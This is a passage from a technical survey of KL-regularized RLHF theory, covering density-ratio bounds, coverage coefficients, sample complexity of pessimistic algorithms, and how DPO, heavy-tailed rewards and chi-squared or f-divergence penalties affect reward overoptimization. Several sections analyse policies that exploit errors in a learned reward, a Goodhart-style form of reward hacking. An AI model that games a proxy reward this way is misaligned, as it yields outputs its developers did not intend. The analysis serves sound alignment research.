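A text can have a huge density ratio even when every token's ratio is small. If the example had 20 tokens and β were 0.05, no token would be more than twice as likely under π* as under the reference, but the correct text would be about a million times as likely. Foster and colleagues show how this affects the computation required for learning.

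They measure computation by the number of responses an algorithm samples. The policies have the form π_ref·exp(θ·φ/β)/Z, with d features φ that the algorithm sees only for responses it has sampled. Rewards have a range of 1. In the worst case, an algorithm either needs ratings for at least an eighth of all possible responses or has to draw at least on the order of

min{ C, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2) }

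samples. In the hard problem, a single hidden response earns a high reward. The algorithm can search for the right θ, which takes exponentially many tries in d, or sample from the reference about C times until the response appears. With β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, both exponentials are about 22,000. Sampling from any other policy in the class, and not just from the reference, does not remove this limit.

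Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, shows that good coverage is also enough under some conditions. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference and requests ratings only when the difference between their features is sufficiently new. It then repeatedly fits a linear reward, ignores the estimate wherever the rated pairs give too little information, and explores by rejection sampling from the reference. Up to logarithms, it needs on the order of R²d²/(β·min{ε,β}) ratings. The number of ratings does not depend on C, but the number of samples does, because it is C·R²/β² times the square of the number of ratings. Each response from the final policy also takes on the order of C draws.

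The result requires the optimal policy to have exactly this linear form, and Foster and colleagues leave nonlinear policies open. They also prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm that explores only with policies from the class can both use ratings efficiently and run in time polynomial in d and exp(1/β). This rules out replacing the extra sampling with a method that only modifies the DPO loss to encourage exploration.

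Another of their algorithms replaces C with the largest token ratio, which is at most 2 in the 20-token example. This requires the optimal policy to have the linear form at every token, which a linear reward for the whole text does not guarantee. The algorithm must also be able to continue from any partial text it has already visited. Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, keeps the reward model, KL penalty and policy class fixed and changes only how the learner may query the generator. The number of queries can then differ exponentially between a learner that chooses which partial text to continue and one that always starts from the beginning.

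### Choices and chance

Now suppose the next state is random, as when an agent sends a message and waits for an answer. The policy can change how often it sends the message, but not how people respond to it. The probabilities of the responses are the same under π* and the reference, so they cancel in the density ratio of a path. They do not cancel in the proof, because Q* now contains the average value of the next state, while the path continues from the state that actually occurred. The sum becomes

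β·log L = total reward − V*(s_1) + Ξ,

where Ξ adds up, over all steps, the expected value of the next state minus its actual value. Ξ is zero on average but positive on an unlucky path.

For example, suppose an agent can do nothing, which pays 0, or take a gamble that pays 1 with probability ½ and otherwise 0. The reference does each half the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gambles 99.3% of the time, so a path with a gamble is 1.99 times as likely as under the reference, whether the agent wins or loses. On the losing path, the reward is 0, V*(s_1) is 0.431 and Ξ is 0.5, which gives L = exp(0.069/0.1) = 1.99. If the policy could also change the gamble's odds, it would make losing rarer, and a path without reward would be 0.00018 times as likely as under the reference.

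A single gamble does little harm to coverage, but if every loss leads to another promising gamble, the log ratio can keep growing along a path with no reward.

A random stopping time also breaks the bound. Liu studies problems in which every episode ends after each step with probability 1/H, so that H, the effective horizon, is the average number of steps. This is equivalent to the usual discounting of future rewards. Consider one state with two actions that both lead back to it, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The reference chooses each half the time, and the optimal policy chooses the rewarded one with probability

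p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/β)).

A path that takes only the rewarded action, N times, has a density ratio of (2p)^N. At β = 1, this is 45 for N = 10 and about 3 × 10^16 for N = 100. The ratio has no upper limit, because an episode can be arbitrarily long and its total reward has no maximum. Long paths of this kind are extremely rare even under the optimal policy. With H = 10, the probability that an episode begins with 100 rewarded actions in a row is about 7 × 10^−19.

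### A power law for events

Because the largest ratios fall on rare paths, Liu bounds the probability of events, meaning sets of paths. If an event has probability q under π*, its probability under the reference is at least

e^(−2.75H/β) · q^(1 + 6H/β).

This holds for all reference policies and transition probabilities when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The table gives the guaranteed reference probability for three events.

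| β | q = 0.5 | q = 0.01 | q = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10H | 0.25 | 0.00048 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2H | 0.016 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| H | 0.0005 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

With deterministic transitions and a fixed number of steps, the reference probability at β = 10H could fall only from 0.01 to 0.009. Under the power law, it could fall to 0.00048, a factor of 21, and this factor grows as the event becomes rarer. At β = H, the power-law guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice, even for fairly common events.

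The proof starts from the fact that q is the average of L over the event under the reference. For any α > 0, Hölder's inequality turns this into

P_ref(event) ≥ q^(1 + 1/α) / ( E_π*[L^α] )^(1/α).

Liu sets α = β/(6H) and shows that E_π*[L^α] is at most e^0.457, or about 1.58. Raising this bound to the power 6H/β gives the first factor of the theorem.

To bound the average, Liu uses the formula for β·log L. The total reward is at most the number of steps, which has mean H and is rarely many times larger. Ξ is harder to bound because a single step can change it by as much as H. However, values always lie between 0 and H, and Liu shows that the expected sum of the remaining variances is at most 2H² from any point on the path. Ξ is therefore typically of order H, whereas the per-step bound alone would allow a variance of H³ over H steps and a typical size of H^1.5. It follows that log L is of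 order H/β.

The 6 in the exponent can fall to 5 if the 2.75 rises to 4.43, but this method cannot bring the 6 below 4.79. In 900 small random problems, the logarithm of E_π*[L^α] never exceeded 8% of its bound, so the reference often covers the optimum much better than the theorem guarantees.

### How far the power law can improve

For learning, the relevant events are usually visits to particular state-action pairs. Let the coverage coefficient C be the largest ratio between the share of time that π* spends on a pair and the share that the reference spends on it. If the reference can reach only S states, Liu proves that

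C ≤ exp( (2S − 1)·H/β ).

In the two-loop problem, C is 2p, which is less than 2, even though the ratio for paths is unbounded. In the proof, the share of time in each state is a sum over trees that connect all the states, divided by the total of such sums for all states. Each tree is a product of S − 1 transition probabilities, and the policy changes each of these by a factor of at most exp(H/β). The numerator and the denominator each contribute S − 1 such factors, and the action contributes one more, so the cap is exp((2S − 1)H/β). At β = 10H, the cap is 6.7 for ten states and about 440 million for a hundred.

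A chain of gambles shows that some power of q is unavoidable with many states. At each link, the agent can either quit, earning nothing, or go on. Going on leads with equal probability to a state worth H, where the path stays, or to the next link. The reference goes on half the time, so from each link it reaches the next with probability ¼. At β = H, ignoring early stopping, the optimal policy goes on about 67% of the time and reaches the next link with probability 0.335.

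After 20 links, the optimal policy is still on the chain with probability 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the reference with probability 9 × 10⁻¹³. The ratio is about 350, although these paths have earned no reward and the bound for deterministic transitions would be e ≈ 2.7. Each further link multiplies the ratio by 1.34. If q is the optimal policy's probability of still being on the chain, the reference's probability is roughly q^1.27, so no bound of the form q divided by a constant can hold for chains of every length. Liu's general lower bound on the exponent is 1 + κH/β for β ≥ H, with κ between 0.045 and 0.135. Both the upper and lower bounds give an extra power of order H/β, but their constants differ by a factor of more than 40.

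### Multiplying the ratios step by step

A simpler approach is to bound the ratio at every step and multiply the bounds. Hao and colleagues do this for Q-learning with a fixed number of steps H. Q-learning goes through the data one transition at a time and adjusts its value estimate for the state and action it has just seen. They replace the usual maximum over actions with the log-average formula for V*. With S states, A actions and data that cover the optimum with coefficient C, their algorithm without pessimism needs on the order of

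exp( H(H+1)/β ) · H⁸·S·A·C/(β·ε)

transitions, up to logarithms. At step h, at most H − h + 1 units of reward remain, and comparing the learned policy with the optimal one can cost a factor of exp(2(H − h + 1)/β). The exponents add up to H(H+1)/β. Some of the factors arise when errors in later values spread to earlier steps, and the rest when the proof converts value errors into a loss in J.

At β = 10H, the exponential factor is 3 for ten steps, 24,000 for a hundred and 3 × 10^43 for a thousand. Liu's power law depends only on H/β, so at β = 10H it gives the same guarantee at every horizon. Hao and colleagues note that raising β in proportion to H² would keep their factor bounded, but the optimal policy would then barely differ from the reference. With deterministic transitions, for example, β = H² limits the gain in total reward to 0.25 out of a possible H.

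Their pessimistic version subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each update and never lowers an estimate. The estimates then stay below the true values with high probability, so the proof can measure every error along the paths of π*. This removes the exponential factor and leaves H⁷·S·A·C/(β·ε). Hao and colleagues observe that C is finite when the data come from the reference, but they do not bound it, and it can be large.

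### The cost in samples

Liu's algorithm, pessimistic soft value iteration, estimates the rewards and transitions from all the data and repeatedly recomputes every value with a penalty for uncertainty. It extends the pessimistic argument for bandits to whole paths. The algorithm's loss is at most 2·E_π*[ min{Z²/β, Z} ], where Z is the total amount by which it undervalues the steps of a path.

A penalty based on the full range of values is of order H/√n at each step. Over H steps, Z is of order H²/√n, and its square gives a factor of H⁴. Liu's second penalty uses the observed variance of the next value. Since the variances along a path add up to order H² instead of H³, this saves a factor of H. For K state-action pairs and independently sampled transitions whose distribution covers the optimum with coefficient C, the algorithm needs on the order of

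K·C·H³/(β·ε)

samples when β ≥ 1.4H, up to logarithms. No algorithm can do better in the worst case. For smaller β, the proven rate has H⁴, or H³ once every relevant pair has enough samples.

When the data are paths from the reference, the power law replaces the assumption about C. For β ≥ 1.4H, the algorithm then needs at most on the order of

H · ( K·H³/(β·ε) )^(1 + 6H/β)

transitions, up to logarithms. At β = 10H, reducing ε tenfold takes about 40 times as much data, and at β = 1.4H about 190,000 times as much.

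Part of this increase is necessary. Liu places a chain in front of many small decisions. The optimal policy reaches these decisions just often enough for mistakes to matter, and the reference reaches them much less often. Any algorithm then needs a number of samples that grows as (1/ε)^(1 + κH/β). Since κ is small, a tenfold reduction in ε requires only slightly more than ten times the data at β = 10H. The extra factor becomes large only when H/ε exceeds about ten million, so the number of samples actually needed at ordinary accuracies remains uncertain.

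In a simulation, the loss grew more slowly with the horizon H under the variance-based penalty than under the range-based one. With four million samples, β = 8H and horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 64, the loss grew as H^2.16 with the variance-based penalty and H^3.06 with the range-based one, close to the H² and H³ growth of their bounds on this problem. The same estimator lost less with no penalty than with either one. The constants in the theory are also far too large for practical use. At this sample size, the explicit bound for the variance-based penalty is at least 34,000 times the loss from keeping the reference policy.

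### When the estimator without a penalty fails

Skipping the penalty can be disastrous when β is small and the reference has many rare actions. In Liu's single-decision example, the reference takes a main action half the time. That action leads to a state worth about H with probability ¾ and to a worthless state otherwise. The reference spreads the other half of its probability evenly over m rare actions, each of which succeeds with probability only ½.

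Suppose H = 20 and β = 0.4, with 10,000 rare actions and 200,000 transitions, of which about 10,000 are decisions. Each rare action appears 0.5 times on average. Roughly 1,700 of them appear at least once and succeed every time, so the estimator assigns them the maximum value. Their combined reference probability is only about 0.09, but their apparent advantage over the main action multiplies their odds by about 140,000. The learned policy therefore almost always chooses one of them, and its true success rate falls from about ¾ to ½.

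In Liu's simulations, the estimator without a penalty had an average loss in J of at least 0.27H, or 5.4, at every sample size tested. A pessimistic estimator with a simpler penalty than the one in the theorems lost at most 0.05 on average from 20,000 transitions onward. Liu also proves that if the number of rare actions grows with the dataset, the estimator without a penalty loses at least about 0.09H, however large the dataset, whenever β is below a constant multiple of H/log n.

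The reference policy covers the optimal policy well in this example, since the density ratios add up to at most 6 over all state-action pairs. The learner fails because it has too little data on the actions that the optimal policy avoids. Under a strong penalty, a few lucky outcomes could not shift so much probability. Liu leaves open whether pessimism is needed in that case.

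## What the bound does not protect against, and how other penalties compare

The bound exp(R/β) applies to the exact optimum for a reward with range R. A trained policy can fit the reward on nearly all of the reference model's outputs and still exceed the bound, as if R were much larger. Some rewards have no useful limit on their range. The bound can also be so large that all the damage from optimizing a wrong reward model occurs well below it. Other penalties give different bounds, one of which grows only linearly in R/β.

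### Policies that imply an unbounded reward

DPO's implicit reward is β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. If it were right for every response, the policy would be π*. But the comparisons involve only responses from the reference, and the DPO loss does not limit the implicit reward on other responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference produces only two of three possible responses. If the policy's implicit reward is slightly too low on both, their probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remainder can go to the third. If it does, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite and J is −∞, however small the reward error on reference data.

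The problem remains even though language models give every text some probability. Suppose the third response has a reference probability of 10⁻¹², all three responses are equally good, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy is then the reference itself. If the implicit reward is 0.01 too low on the two common responses, their probabilities shrink by a factor of e^(−0.1), and the third response gets the remaining 9.5%. That makes it about 95 billion times as likely as under the reference, and its implicit reward is about 2.5 higher than that of the others. The root-mean-square error on reference data is only 0.01, but the loss in J is 0.23.

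Standard RLHF avoids this by fitting a separate reward model, whose output developers usually clip or normalize. If the learned reward lies between −R′ and R′, the exact optimum's divergence from the reference is at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues combine this bound with KL-ball coverage, a condition in which a coefficient C_ε bounds the density ratio of every policy whose average divergence from the reference is at most ε. With ε = 2R′/β, the loss in J is at most of order C_ε times the root-mean-square reward error. Their bound for DPO needs the all-policy coefficient.

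KL-ball coverage can still be a strong assumption. If a policy produces a response with probability q, a KL divergence of ε allows a density ratio of roughly exp(ε/q) for that response. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, ε is 20, so a response that the policy produces 1% of the time could have a ratio of about 10^868. For the exact optimum, the density-ratio bound is exp(20), or about 500 million, and requires no assumption about the reference. The KL-ball condition is therefore most useful for policies that are not exact optima but whose divergence developers can measure.

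Song and colleagues also propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh, unlabelled responses from the current policy. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% under DPO to 46.4% under HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1. For the model with 2.8 billion, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0. Standard RLHF still had a higher win rate than HyPO.

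The divergence is an average of log ratios, so at least one ratio must be as large as the exponential of the divergence. For the smaller model, that exponential is about 3 × 10¹⁹ under DPO and 6 × 10¹¹ under HyPO. HyPO's extra penalty helps, but the policy is still far from the reference.

Moving towards responses outside the data is sometimes correct. In another example from the same paper, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference writes each a third of the time. Suppose people compare only the first two and prefer the second. Training a policy that is log-linear in these features with DPO then also raises the probability of the third. Once the second response is e times as likely as the first, the three probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both responses in the data have become less likely, which researchers often see in practice. The policy has generalized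 correctly if the third response is the best and overoptimized if it is bad, but we cannot tell which from the comparisons alone.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward used in training as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. It calls a reward heavy-tailed if the probability that the reward exceeds x falls more slowly than every exponential exp(−tx) with t > 0. If U is heavy-tailed, then Z, the average of exp(U/β) under the reference, is infinite for every β, so there is no optimal policy.

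They also prove that some policy then reaches any expected reward you like at a divergence as small as you like. To construct one, choose a threshold t and raise the total probability of responses with reward above t to c/t, keeping their proportions to each other. These responses contribute at least c to the expected reward. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / P_ref(U > t) ],

which goes to zero as t grows, because for a heavy tail log(1/P_ref(U > t)) becomes negligible compared with t.

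For example, suppose P_ref(U > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1. Then the average reward under the reference is 1.5, and the average among responses with reward above t is 1.5t. With c = 10, the construction gives the following.

| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | New probability above t | Expected reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 16.5 | 0.020 |
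| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the policy moves only one part in 100,000 of its probability. If the true value V lies between 0 and 1, the average of V can change by at most 0.00001, so essentially all of the gain in reward is error. Raising c to 1,000 at the same threshold brings the expected reward to about 1,500 at a divergence of 0.03. A KL penalty of any ordinary strength has little effect here.

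Clipping the reward, or passing it through a bounded function, makes R finite and restores the density-ratio bound. For a language model with a limited context, R is always finite, because the model can write only finitely many texts. But if R is a million, the bound exp(R/β) is too large to give any protection, and a policy much like the one in the last row still exists. Clipping can also introduce an error, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent that would disregard very large gains and losses if developers clipped its profits.

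Light tails are enough if the error is also independent of the true value and Z is finite. Since exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), independence lets Z factor in the same way. The optimal policy then gives V the same distribution as training on V alone would. If V is standard normal under the reference model, its average under the optimal policy is 1/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks. Light tails don't guarantee that Z is finite. An exponential tail counts as light under the paper's definition, but if P_ref(U > t) = e^(−t), Z is infinite for β ≤ 1.

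Whether the error is independent of V matters just as much. In one of the paper's examples, V is standard normal and the error averages zero at every value of V. The error has variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise, so high proxy rewards come almost entirely from responses of middling value. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for U has an average V of about 0.9, compared with 10 for the policy trained on V alone.

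To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did one reward model's scores for random token sequences. The other reward model's results on random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. The chat model almost never writes the best one they found, so a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35, and it would gain only about 0.03 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out better exploits. Even where heavy tails exist, training may not find the policies that exploit them at low divergence.

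### Overoptimization within the bound

If the learned reward is wrong, the policy can be bad even when the reward has a modest range and training finds the exact optimum for it. Huang and colleagues argue in their paper on overoptimization that KL regularization is too weak to prevent this.

The paper's example has one prompt, four responses and n comparisons. The reference model gives a safe response half the time, two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each, and a bad response otherwise. The safe response has reward ½ and the bad one 0. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. With probability about 14%, neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner may well pick the wrong one. It can't reliably find the best response in that case, but it should do about as well as always giving the safe one.

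With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.05 and n = 1,000, a learner that guesses wrong writes the worthless rare response 96% of the time. That makes the response about 1,900 times as likely as it is under the reference model, far below the factor of nearly 500 million that the bound exp(R/β) allows.

The remedy in the paper is to penalize the chi-squared divergence. Write w(y) for the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Then

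χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[ (w − 1)² ],

and the new objective is E_ref[w·r] − (β/2)·E_ref[(w − 1)²]. At the optimum, moving a little probability between two responses that the policy writes must not change the objective. The quantity r − β(w − 1) therefore has the same value λ for all of them, and

w(y) = max{ 0, 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β },

with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. If λ were below r_min, every ratio would exceed 1 and the probabilities would sum to more than one. So λ is at least r_min, and

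w(y) ≤ 1 + (r_max − r_min)/β = 1 + R/β.

When R/β = 10, this bound is 11, compared with about 22,026 for the KL penalty. For the earlier example with n = 1,000 and a wrong guess, the next table shows how much less raw reward each optimum earns than a policy that always gives the safe response.

| β | Shortfall with KL | Shortfall with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
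| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.013 |

At β = 1, both policies lose reward because they stay too close to the reference. At smaller values, the KL penalty lets the wrong guess dominate the policy. In this example, a careful choice of β can reduce the shortfall with KL to only about 0.03, at β = 0.145. The paper therefore uses a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β.

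### Why the chi-squared penalty matches the uncertainty

Let ε² be the mean squared error of the learned reward r̂ on reference data. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error under any policy π satisfies

E_π|r̂ − r| = E_ref[ w·|r̂ − r| ] ≤ ε·√(1 + χ²),

where χ² is the policy's divergence from the reference. The right-hand side is at most

ε + (β/2)·χ² + ε²/(2β).

The middle term equals the penalty. When π̂ maximizes the penalized estimate, its penalty therefore cancels the part of its possible error that comes from leaving the reference. For any other policy π′, this gives

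E_π′[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ ε·√C′ + (β/2)·(C′ − 1) + ε + ε²/(2β),

where C′ = 1 + χ²(π′‖π_ref) is the average density ratio of π′. With β = ε/√C′, the total is at most 3ε·√C′. Up to a constant, this matches the lower bound by Huang, Block and colleagues for algorithms that sample from the reference and query an imperfect reward model.

The argument fails for KL because a policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference model and still have a very large chi-squared divergence. For example, if a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference model, its KL divergence is about 0.15 and its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

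Huang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. χPO replaces DPO's log w with w + log w and clips large differences in implicit reward. Using w + log w amounts to penalizing the policy by (β/2)·χ² + β·KL. They keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the rewards of those responses can't be recovered from the policy. With the logarithm included, the ratio w is still at most 1 + R/β.

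A summarization experiment compared χPO with DPO by training a one-billion-parameter model three times at each setting, with GPT-4o judging the results. At β = 0.05, the win rates after one pass through the data were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, a difference within the error. After four passes, they were 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005, DPO fell from 14.7% after one pass to 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed between 50.6% and 52.8%. The two methods' best results were almost equal, so χPO's advantage is mostly robustness to long training and small β. Some of that robustness comes simply from a stronger penalty, since χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty at the same β.

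### The costs of a linear bound

The chi-squared penalty limits rare good responses as strongly as rare bad ones. At β = 0.05, the KL-regularized optimal policy solves the earlier one-in-a-million problem 99.8% of the time. With the chi-squared penalty at the same β, a correct solution becomes at most 21 times as likely, so the success rate is about 0.002%. A 50% success rate would require lowering β to about 0.000002, compared with 0.072 for KL.

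The bounds on lost reward differ in the same way. Sampling from the reference and keeping only the best responses, A*, incurs a penalty of β·log(1/ρ) under KL and (β/2)·(1/ρ − 1) under chi-squared, where ρ = π_ref(A*) is the probability that the reference produces one of these responses. Each penalty is also an upper bound on the raw reward lost under the corresponding optimal policy, so the chi-squared guarantee gets worse much faster as good responses become rare.

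A pure chi-squared penalty can also give some responses zero probability. For the question about the blue sky at β = 0.02, the optimal policy gives the two best answers probabilities of 0.19 and 0.81 and never produces the other two. If the reward model underrates a good response, the policy may stop producing it, and further sampling from that policy won't reveal the mistake.

β is also harder to choose, because the best value depends on C′, which developers don't know. If they instead set β in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, the guarantee has a factor of C′ instead of √C′, which is ten times worse when C′ is 100. Even with the best β, the loss in raw reward falls only as 1/√n.

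The guarantee also relies on the Bradley-Terry model. When no reward function explains people's choices, Huang and colleagues prove that covering one target policy is not enough. In their example, the reference covers an equilibrium policy with a ratio of at most 2, yet every algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 on one of two problems, however much data it has.

### Curvature and coverage

KL and chi-squared are f-divergences, which have the form E_ref[f(w)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. KL has f(w) = w·log w, half the chi-squared divergence has f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, and the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), has f(w) = −log w. Wherever the optimal ratio w is positive, it satisfies f′(w) = (r − λ)/β. With λ fixed, a small increase in reward therefore raises the ratio by that increase divided by β·f″(w).

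For half the chi-squared divergence f″ is 1, for KL it is 1/w, and for forward KL it is 1/w². A response that is already 1,000 times as likely as under the reference thus reacts 1,000 times as strongly to a reward error under KL as under chi-squared, and a million times as strongly under forward KL. For small errors Δ = r̂ − r, the loss on the regularized objective is at most about

(1/(2β)) · E_ref[ Δ²/f″(w) ],

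with w taken at the optimum. This is the mean squared error over reference data for chi-squared and over responses from π* for KL. For forward KL, each squared error under π* carries a further factor of w. Relative to reference data, the coverage coefficient therefore enters to the power of zero, one or two.

In their 2025 paper on f-divergences, Zhao and colleagues study functions f whose second derivative is at least some α > 0. For these penalties, a learner needs on the order of log N/(α·β·ε) ratings from the reference, with no coverage coefficient and no pessimism. They prove a matching lower bound. The main step is that the regularizer is strongly convex when squared changes in the ratio are averaged over the reference, which gives

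loss ≤ Var_ref(Δ)/(2αβ)

for errors of any size. With β = 0.1, α = 1, R = 1 and an error with standard deviation 0.01, the loss is at most 0.0005. The corresponding KL bound, which has an extra factor of exp(R/β), was 11. In simulations with two responses, and with linear rewards, poorer coverage clearly increased the loss under KL but had little effect under chi-squared once there was enough data.

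These losses are measured on different objectives, so comparing them takes care. On the one-in-a-million problem, the chi-squared penalty makes the rare correct answer matter so little that even the optimal policy almost never gives it. A learner that has never seen a correct answer therefore loses almost nothing on that objective, so it doesn't need coverage.

### Forward KL

With the penalty β·KL(π_ref‖π), the optimal ratio is

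w(y) = β/(λ − r(y)),

where λ is above r_max. The largest ratio is at least 1, so λ is at most r_max + β, and every response keeps at least 1/(1 + R/β) of its reference probability. At R/β = 10 this is one eleventh, whereas the ordinary KL penalty guarantees only 1/22,026. The same quantity appears in the analysis of *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, as a term β·log(1 + R/β).

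Forward KL is much more permissive in the other direction, where the policy raises a response's probability above the reference's. When β is at most R, the ratio has no upper bound that depends only on R and β. Suppose there are two responses, the reference gives the better one probability p, and β is less than R. As p goes to zero, the optimal policy's probability for that response approaches 1 − β/R, so its ratio grows as 1/p. Any upper bound must therefore also depend on the reference. One such bound is the rank bound, which holds for all these penalties because w never decreases with reward.

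In the earlier example, all responses are equally good, but the reward model scores one that the reference model writes one time in a million too high by 1. At β = 0.1, the learned policy writes that response 0.001% of the time with the chi-squared penalty, 2.2% with KL and 90% with forward KL. If the high score were correct, these percentages would be how often the policy writes the best response.

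The table compares the penalties. In each row, λ takes a different value to make the probabilities sum to one. The last column gives the loss on each penalty's own objective, omitting constants and all logarithms except log N.

| Penalty, times β | Ratio w at the optimum | Upper bound on w | Bound at R/β = 10 | Ratings for loss ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | exp(r/β)/Z | exp(R/β) | 22,026 | D²_π*·log N/(β·ε), with pessimism |
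| χ²/2 | max{0, 1 + (r − λ)/β} | 1 + R/β | 11 | log N/(β·ε) |
| χ²/2 + KL | Solves w + log w = (r − λ)/β | 1 + R/β | 11 | log N/(β·ε) |
| f-divergence with f″ ≥ α | Solves f′(w) = (r − λ)/β, or 0 | 1 + R/(αβ) | 1 + 10/α | log N/(α·β·ε) |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | β/(λ − r) | β/(β − R) if β > R, otherwise none | None | C·D²_π*·log N/(β·ε), with pessimism |

Zhao and colleagues proved the forward-KL rate in a 2026 paper. The earlier analysis in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gave the slow rate and required the reference to cover every policy within a forward-KL ball. The new algorithm is pessimistic, like the one for ordinary KL, but it needs a different proof because the mean squared error may not be largest under π*. The corresponding derivative is now a kind of skewness, which can be positive or negative.

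Zhao and colleagues instead compare the loss with itself. Let g = r − r̂, which is never negative under pessimism. Since π̂ is optimal for r̂, its loss is at most the sum of g·(π* − π̂) over all responses. A convexity inequality splits twice this sum into the loss itself and a remainder that depends only on g and the optimal ratio w. Subtracting the loss from both sides leaves

loss ≤ (2/β) · E_ref[ w²·g² ].

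The policy π̂ no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the reference only has to cover π*. If there are S prompts with A responses each, and the rewards of different responses are unrelated, the algorithm needs on the order of C²·S·A/(β·ε) ratings. The lower bound, which comes from problems with a uniform reference, is S·A/(β·ε), so the right power of C is not yet known. The fast rate again becomes a slow one when β is small. For two responses, the worst-case loss is at least of order min{1/(β·n), 1/√n}.
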